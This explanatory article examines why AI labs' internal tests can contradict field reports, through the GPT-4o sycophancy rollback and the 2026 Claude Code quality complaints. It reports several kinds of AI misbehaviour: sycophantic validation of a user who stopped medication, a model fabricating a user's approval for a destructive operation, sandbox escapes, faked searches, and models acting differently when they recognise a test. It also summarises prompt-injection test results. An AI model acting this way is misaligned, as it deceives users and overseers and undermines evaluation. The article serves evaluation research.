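# When AI labs' internal tests contradict reports from users and red-teamers

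## How labs test models and why reports from use can disagree

A company's own tests may show a new AI model behaving well while users report that it flatters them into bad decisions or deletes their files. Every company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has to decide which to believe. These companies, known as labs, decide whether to release, keep or withdraw a model mainly on the basis of internal evaluations, which are tests that the lab designs, runs and scores itself. The people who run the tests and metrics, the central evaluators, normally have the final say.

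A field report is an account of specific model behaviour by someone who used or probed the model. That person may be a paying customer, an employee trying the model before launch or an outside security researcher. Some field reports describe a drop in quality, such as a coding assistant that has started making careless mistakes, and others describe harmful behaviour.

A lab overrules a field report when it decides against it, either by dismissing the report as mistaken or by accepting that the event happened but blaming an odd prompt or the user's settings. Leaving the report without action has the same effect, even though nobody has decided anything. Overruling is correct when the report is wrong, but if the report is right, the lab has made an error called a miss, where it concludes that a real fault doesn't exist. The opposite error is a false alarm, where the lab concludes that there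 is a fault when there isn't one.

### The stages before and after release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that OpenAI ran on ChatGPT models at that time. Offline test sets were fixed collections of prompts on topics such as mathematics, coding and personality, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. Experienced staff also spent hours talking with the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", to catch what automatic scoring missed. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block a launch.

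OpenAI also red-teams its most capable models and risky new products, which means its own staff or outsiders deliberately try to make the model fail. The last step is an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while the others keep the old one. OpenAI then compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also uses models to test other models. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. It describes an automated audit in which an older Claude model plays the user, simulates tools and tries to provoke misconduct. The audit consisted of about 4,100 investigations of each configuration, and an older Claude model also scored the results.

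Labs monitor real use, starting with their own staff and continuing after release. Anthropic's monitoring software found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the internal responses it checked. In one of them, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. Monitoring can catch such behaviour without a test designer having to think of the scenario in advance, but only after it has occurred in real work.

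### How a good score and a bad report can both be accurate

A test set covers only the situations its designers thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI was researching problems close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but its launch checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that month after it scored well on those checks, despite the unease of some expert testers. The good scores had little bearing on the sycophancy that users later reported.

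Coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, create a different kind of gap between tests and use. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when the user had edited files during the task. A test in which nobody else edits the files would not reveal this. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex to avoid the behaviour and wrote a new test for it. Anthropic lists very long tasks, several models working together, and conversations in languages other than English as gaps in its own testing.

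Sometimes the test covers the situation but measures something else. A thumbs-up records that a person liked an answer, and people often like flattery, so an A/B test built on such ratings can favour a sycophantic model. The A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update came out well. The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is in use. OpenAI published chat-based safety scores for GPT-5.2-Codex but warned that they do not reflect real-world risk for a coding model. It had built the prompts around cases that earlier models handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic.

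Labs also ship products that differ from what they test. Anthropic mainly tests the model itself, not the apps around it. In Fable 5.1 as sold, automatic filters send some requests, such as those about cybersecurity, to an older model. The security firm Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one set of coding tasks, the older model answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests the older model answered, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 369 may have been easier cases, but a test of the model alone could still have found almost no successful attacks while a customer accurately reported one on the product.

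Settings can also change without anyone noticing. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had included thinking, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because a default in Anthropic's interface had changed.

Reports from use are also biased. People mostly write in when something goes wrong, so complaints can show that a failure occurs but not how often. Red-teamers' reports are even more selective, because red-teamers keep trying until the model fails. Gray Swan's attacking program had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, but at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A report that listed only those 31 scenarios would be accurate about what an attacker can achieve but badly misleading about the usual outcome.

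Users who blame a new model for a change may also be seeing ordinary variation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. The median variation while a single model was in service was larger than the median difference between one model and the next. OpenAI's adjustments to the product during those periods may account for part of the variation within a single model.

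### When a model recognises a test

All of these reasons would also apply to tests of a bridge or a drug. Tests of language models have a further problem, because the models can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently when they do. Researchers call the ability to tell the difference "evaluation awareness".

Traditional tests look very different from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave transcripts to the company's GPT-5.2 model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from production (live use). The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Most of the evaluations were recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

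Models from more than one lab can tell tests from real use, and the ability is growing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models by the chance that each ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

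Labs usually check whether a model recognizes a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This method can fail badly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. When the institute asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so a count of remarks would have suggested that recognition had fallen.

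Donnelly and colleagues tried an alternative, which was to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They trained a model to add a "§" sign to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the current methods they checked could reliably predict the sign from the activations.

Recognising a test matters to the dispute between tests and reports only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence for that is less uniform. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much a model's own values bias its answers. A note at the start of each prompt saying that the model was being evaluated nearly eliminated the bias in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed it in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026), a similar note made models distort information less and take risky routes less often, but also made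 them underperform slightly more. Telling a model about an evaluation is a stronger cue than letting it guess, so neither experiment measures how a model behaves when it only suspects a test.

Anthropic weakened the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 associated with recognizing a test. The model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions then rose modestly, while other results changed little, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

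*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that some models instead comply more readily with harmful requests when they detect a test, apparently because nothing real is at stake. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on openly available models in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested hardly changed the answers. A test result is therefore less reliable when the model recognizes the test, but the error could be in either direction.

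Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was in a test. The company writes that it does not trust the set to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Failures too rare for the test

A realistic test that the model does not recognise can still be too small to catch rare behaviour. In one of thousands of trials, one of Anthropic's outside partners saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. When the partner searched its older records, it found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, but acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed this case and several more serious ones that outside evaluators caught.

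When a test finds no failures, a short calculation shows how high the failure rate could still be. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate at which a series with no failures would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For small *p*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

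With 3,000 runs and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot exclude 10,000. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the lab would need 3 million runs without a failure, and 10 failures a day would still be possible.

The calculation overstates how much most real tests show, because it assumes that the runs are independent and resemble actual use. Anthropic's scenarios for Haiku 4.5 were many similar variants of three core situations, and thousands of runs on those three reveal little about how the model behaves in a different one. Some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them, and Anthropic writes that it sees this as an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations,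 not a temporary one.

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the risk of rare behaviours without simply repeating tests many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a given unwanted behaviour. The largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate from a small test to as many as a thousand times more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers repeated answers to a single query. Some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples, whereas an ordinary evaluation draws one or a few. The paper offers a way to estimate these probabilities with less computation. Both methods require somebody to specify the behaviour first, so a fault that nobody at the lab has imagined may first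 be described in a report from use.

### Tests built from real traffic

A lab can address several of these problems at once by testing on messages that users actually wrote. Williams and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, the same graders run on live traffic, so the lab can check how well its internal evaluation predicted the model's behaviour in use.

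OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Models recognising that they were being tested also nearly ceased to be a problem, as GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, practically the same share as for real ones.

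The method did less well on other measures. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous release. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the gap to differences between the replay system and the live product, so a mismatch in setup can make even a test built from real conversations inaccurate.

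The method mostly misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Across 10 million messages in a day, such a behaviour could still occur up to 50 times. A replay of one million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

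A central evaluator who has a worrying report and a clean test result can combine them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The result depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it would detect the fault if it were present.

Suppose a report leads the lab to put the chance of a real fault at 20%, and the lab's test never flags a sound model. In 100 such situations, 20 models have the fault and 80 are sound. A test with 90% sensitivity misses 2 of the 20 faulty models, so 82 models pass, and a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 2.4%. A test with 10% sensitivity misses 18 of the 20, so 98 models pass, and the probability is still about 18%. The lab sees the same clean result in both cases, but it learns almost nothing from the second test. Whether it should act on an 18% chance depends on how much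 harm each kind of mistake would do.

The rarer a fault is, the less likely a test is to catch it. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 realistic, independent runs has about a 26% chance of catching it. A clean result would therefore lower a lab's estimate of the chance that the fault exists only from 20% to about 16%. If the fault is real, it would occur about 1,000 times a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations.

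A test needs to be sensitive to the particular fault that was reported. A test that reliably catches dangerous chemistry advice may be unable to detect that a model deletes files. The direct way to measure this sensitivity is to run the test on models known to have the fault and count how often it catches them. Williams and colleagues did something close to this when they applied their audit retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and found that it would have caught the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence of sensitivity because it rests on a single, fairly common fault.

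## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders began receiving puzzling emails from ChatGPT users who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to a few colleagues and asked them to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed these events for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

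The emails came from delighted users, so a reader at OpenAI had to recognise their praise as a sign that something was wrong. OpenAI also could not easily find out how many other users were having such conversations. Its investigators searched ChatGPT traffic for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

OpenAI built many candidates for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and ran A/B tests on those. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, OpenAI's product team treated how often people returned as an important measure of success.

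Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH by hand and thought it felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

OpenAI described a vaguer warning in its post-mortem of 2 May. It wrote that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some had said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because a lab can more easily write a test for a fault that somebody has named than for general unease.

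OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test scores solely because of its testers' impressions. The company released it because the users who had tried HH liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

Users complained at once that ChatGPT kept giving them unearned praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other reports were more alarming. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI's testers had discussed the model's behavior largely as a matter of tone, but in conversations like this one it was harmful.

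By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, a late March update that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first public explanation, told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". That was accurate compared with HH, but hundreds of millions of people had gone back to a model that was still sycophantic, though less so.

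### How thumbs-up ratings led to flattery

OpenAI shapes how a model responds partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each signal has a weight and measures a different quality, such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

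An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. If its share drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Training now pushes the model toward flattery, even though nobody removed the primary signal or decided that the model should flatter people.

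Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether users would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that GPT-4o could get high scores from this predictor too easily. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always increases the one that is easiest to increase. People press thumbs-down when something has annoyed them, but it is less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up, or why. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

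The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy, which tests of the separate changes could not have shown. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had released only high-level summaries as of July 2025, so outsiders could not check how much each change contributed.

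### What the tests and the testers could detect

The offline tests OpenAI used in its launch decisions did not measure sycophancy, and the omission was avoidable. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test had a different weakness, since flattery can raise every metric it recorded. It was also a poor check on the new training signal, because both used thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to earn these ratings will tend to earn them in an A/B test even if its answers are no more useful.

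The trial also captured users' short-term reactions. In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI had run a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found that, among 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may also lead to heavy use, but the finding makes it hard to treat frequent return visits as a simple sign that users benefit.

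Both sides of the decision therefore rested on evidence from people using the model, so a rule of listening to users would not have settled it. The A/B test could show that many people liked HH but not why, because a thumbs-up click comes without a reason. The testers raised specific objections to what HH was doing, which count as field reports here even though the testers were employees. But a few people trying a model by hand cannot tell how often it behaves that way or how most customers will react.

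The two findings, that users liked HH and that it was sycophantic, were also compatible. OpenAI nevertheless treated users' approval as evidence against the objection. A model that flatters people is at least as likely to do well in an A/B test as one that doesn't, so by Bayes' rule the good result should not have lowered the suspicion of sycophancy. An A/B test would have been better evidence against a complaint that HH was rude or unhelpful, since users would probably have rated it lower for that.

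Specific and heartfelt reports can also favour the worse model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. People briefed on the decision said this was partly because the company found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. OpenAI could check the April complaints against its own rules, which prohibited the conduct they described, whereas the August protesters were describing their attachment to a model.

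### OpenAI's promise and what followed

OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". In its post-mortem, it said that testers had noticed a problem its other measures missed, and that it should have paid closer attention. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to have volunteers try some models before launch, and to treat personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to stop a launch. Its strongest commitment was to let indirect measures or testers' impressions stop a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

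The sycophancy test followed within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports offline test scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests, and found sycophancy 69% less often with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. This improved on the trial of HH because OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy directly in live traffic. The offline score deserves a little more caution because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model may have learned to avoid flattery that the grader can detect while keeping subtler kinds.

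OpenAI then extended its tests to related harms. In October 2025, it added test sets for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for conversations with people who may be delusional or manic, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. By May 2026, it was using simulated users that keep up long, difficult conversations and adapt to the model's replies. Its later system cards contain less information about sycophancy itself. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives no score for it, and neither do the safety sections of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

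Worse results on the new tests did not necessarily stop a release. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version it replaced, both offline and, with low statistical confidence, in early live measurements. OpenAI launched it and said it was investigating further. The model was still better than the August version, and OpenAI's May 2025 promise did not require it to block every model that did worse on one measure.

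A sharper conflict appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the ChatGPT models released that August. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that violated OpenAI's policy tripled, from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model from May had a higher rate still, 14.8%. OpenAI had made these conversations deliberately hard, so the rates don't measure how often violations occur in ordinary use. OpenAI shipped GPT-5.6 Sol after live tests showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and said it would investigate the disparity.

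In that decision, as in the one about HH, a reassuring live trial outweighed a warning from another source. This trial was better because it measured harmful replies instead of approval. But OpenAI had itself cautioned with GPT-5.1 that such replies are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the live figures have wide margins of error. Finding no increase in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

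It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch because its testers felt uneasy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use, but these are formal tests, introduced with other controls after a security incident. System cards are also unlikely to record such a case, because OpenAI publishes them for models it releases, and a candidate that testers stopped would normally not have one.

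In its March 2026 release notes, OpenAI still acknowledged that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", and it credited user feedback for changes to GPT-5.3 Instant. The commercial pressure that favoured HH has also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

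### Whether launching first was defensible

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, wrote on the day of the post-mortem that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. Lambert was more forgiving. A lab weighs around a hundred or more signals before a release, and nearly all of them favoured HH. New models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and testers can talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. Lambert considered the release an honest error that lasted about three and a half days and that OpenAI handled well.

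There is a serious argument for launching despite testers' hunches and watching closely. If only one hunch in ten is right, a lab that always acts on them delays nine sound updates for each bad one it stops. That policy is worthwhile only if a bad launch does more than nine times as much damage as a needless delay. The damage may well be smaller than that when the fault is obvious to users and the lab can undo it over a weekend.

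The case for launching HH is weaker than this suggests. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even a few days of encouraging people to stop their medication could do harm that a rollback would not repair. Once Model Behavior had raised concerns about sycophancy, OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days to run an existing sycophancy test on HH and older versions. Including versions from before March might have shown that GG was sycophantic too.

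GG is the bigger problem for the defence. Loud complaints led OpenAI to reverse HH in days, but sycophancy in ChatGPT had already prompted emails to the company's leaders in March, and a less conspicuous form of it lasted until GPT-5 became the default in August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show what the April update caused, because HH was in full service for only a few days and some of the problems began before it. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April, had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. A count of cases also cannot show how many of these people would have fallen ill without a chatbot, or whether the rate was higher than with earlier models. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI. eWeek's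 *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) calls this the first major investigation of how a chatbot behaves. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, as Levy (2026) describes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, but their lawsuits contain allegations, not findings.

The crisis cases are relevant to how much harm a missed problem could do. In April OpenAI treated the objection to HH mainly as a matter of style and weighed it against the update's popularity. In its post-mortem, the company admitted that it had not been focusing on how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A model that agrees with everything can be dangerous for those users, and they may be the least likely to give it a thumbs-down.

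## Complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained on GitHub, Reddit and X that it had become careless and forgetful and gave up too soon. Most were software developers, who could check its work line by line and often had logs of everything it did. The complaints concerned lost quality rather than harmful conduct, although faulty code can do damage once somebody runs it.

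Anthropic started looking into the complaints in early March and published its findings on 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. At first it could not tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its internal evaluations reproduced the problems. It eventually traced them to three changes in the software around the model. The model had not changed, and developers who called it directly through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) were unaffected.

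### Three changes in six weeks

| Shipped | Change | Models affected | Reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort down from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 7 April for business and API-key users, 22 April for Pro and Max subscribers |
| 26 March | Removal of older reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated it on every turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 10 April |
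| 16 April | Length limits in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen, and used up customers' allowances quickly. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, medium effort scored slightly lower but was much faster on most tasks. The tests had detected a loss, and Anthropic decided the speed was worth it. A small average loss can hide a larger one on the hardest tasks, and many of the complaints came from people doing complex engineering.

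Anthropic announced the new default of medium effort in its release notes of 4 March and explained it in a dialog in Claude Code. When users reported that the agent felt less intelligent, the company made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. Anthropic now calls the change the wrong tradeoff and dates its reversal to 7 April. According to that day's release notes, it restored high effort only for Team and Enterprise customers, API-key users and people using Claude through cloud platforms. It did the same for individual Pro and Max subscribers on 22 April, two days after the date it gives for resolving all three issues.

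The third change came on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or opens a file. The line also limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out. A drop of that size on one test could be partly chance, though its appearance in both models makes that less likely. Users were unlikely to identify the cause themselves, because the entries for 16 April in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) do not mention the new line,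 and anyone who noticed worse code that week would naturally have suspected Opus 4.7.

### The bug that discarded earlier reasoning

As Claude works through a task, Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history and sends that history with each new request, so the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model. Processing a long history takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic stores the processed version in a cache. If the user is away for more than an hour, the cache expires and Anthropic has to process the whole history again at the next request. Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a history with 900,000 tokens, or word fragments, in a comment reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

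Anthropic wanted to make that first request cheaper. When a user returned after an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop the older reasoning once, keep the most recent block, and then go back to saving everything. Because of the bug, the instruction to drop older reasoning stayed on for the rest of the session, so every later request had the API keep only the latest block.

Suppose a developer comes back from lunch to a half-finished repair. Claude works out that it must change the same function in two files, and edits the first. A few turns later, the history still contains the edit but not the reasoning behind it, so Claude may forget the second file or undo the first change. The reasoning could disappear sooner if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, because that message began a new turn and Claude lost even the reasoning for the current step. Users saw this as forgetfulness,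 repetition and odd tool choices.

The bug probably also made customers' allowances run out sooner, because requests with missing reasoning no longer matched the cache. By coincidence, Anthropic announced on the same day, 26 March, that session limits would run down faster at peak hours. The company expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026). The announced change was a real reason for customers to run out of usage sooner, which made it easy to overlook a second cause.

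The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and internal use by Anthropic's staff. It took effect only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a test that opened a new session and finished promptly would never have triggered it.

Staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one because they were trying out new features. Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how its servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tested the public build. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

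Under these conditions, an attempt to reproduce the bug was very likely to fail even though the bug was real, so a failure should have done little to lower Anthropic's suspicion. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. That removes one difference between employees and customers, but an employee on the public build would still have missed this bug in most command-line sessions.

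Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when using Opus 4.6. Anthropic is therefore giving the reviewer access to more code, though finding one bug in hindsight is limited evidence that it would catch future bugs.

### Laurenzo's analysis and Cherny's reply

On 2 April, while the bug was still active, a GitHub user complained that Claude Code "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes how readers used a LinkedIn post to connect the account to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The complaint included an analysis of 6,852 session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

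*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives a full analysis with the same figures. Claude wrote the text using data from the logs of Ben Vanik, the developer who owns the benvanik account. The analysis compares a good period, 30 January to 12 February, with a bad one, 8 to 23 March. Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited in the good period, but only 2.0 in the bad one. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

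Laurenzo blamed a loss of reasoning and connected it to a change Anthropic had begun on 5 March, when it started hiding the model's reasoning from users. By 8 March, when independent complaints of a decline appeared, more than half of the reasoning blocks in the logs were hidden, and from 12 March all of them were.

Each block of Claude's reasoning had a code attached, called a signature, which the analysis used to estimate how much Claude was still reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the reasoning. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. The estimates also varied more between hours of the day after the reasoning was hidden, which the analysis took as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy.

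Boris Cherny replied on GitHub and posted the same answer on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. Cherny wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. Hidden reasoning does not appear in a user's local logs, so Claude might have mistaken its absence there for a drop in reasoning. Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced reasoning: the medium effort default and "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model set the amount of reasoning for each turn.

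The analysis's figures support Cherny's claim about the display. Most of the decline happened before Anthropic began hiding the reasoning. The estimated median length was already about 560 characters in the first five days of March, when nearly all of the reasoning was still visible, and it was about 600 after Anthropic had hidden all of it.

Cherny's remark about the logs is less convincing, because the analysis used signatures to get around the missing text. Of the two changes he offered, only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the drop, which was already visible in February, before the March change in effort.

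### Which findings held up

Anthropic's post-mortem confirmed the main complaint, that Claude Code got worse in March. It also supported the broader argument that complex work suffers when the model reasons less or loses track of its earlier reasoning. The bug could also explain the last part of the logs, where user interruptions nearly doubled again between 24 March and 1 April, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. Nobody has published a check of whether it does.

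Two of the analysis's explanations conflict with Anthropic's account. The company did not list hidden reasoning among the causes it gave, and it denies intentionally degrading its models. Outsiders cannot verify the denial without access to its servers, but the evidence for rationing was weak. After Anthropic began hiding the reasoning, its estimated length was shorter outside working hours than during them, and one of the most striking hourly figures was based on only 13 blocks.

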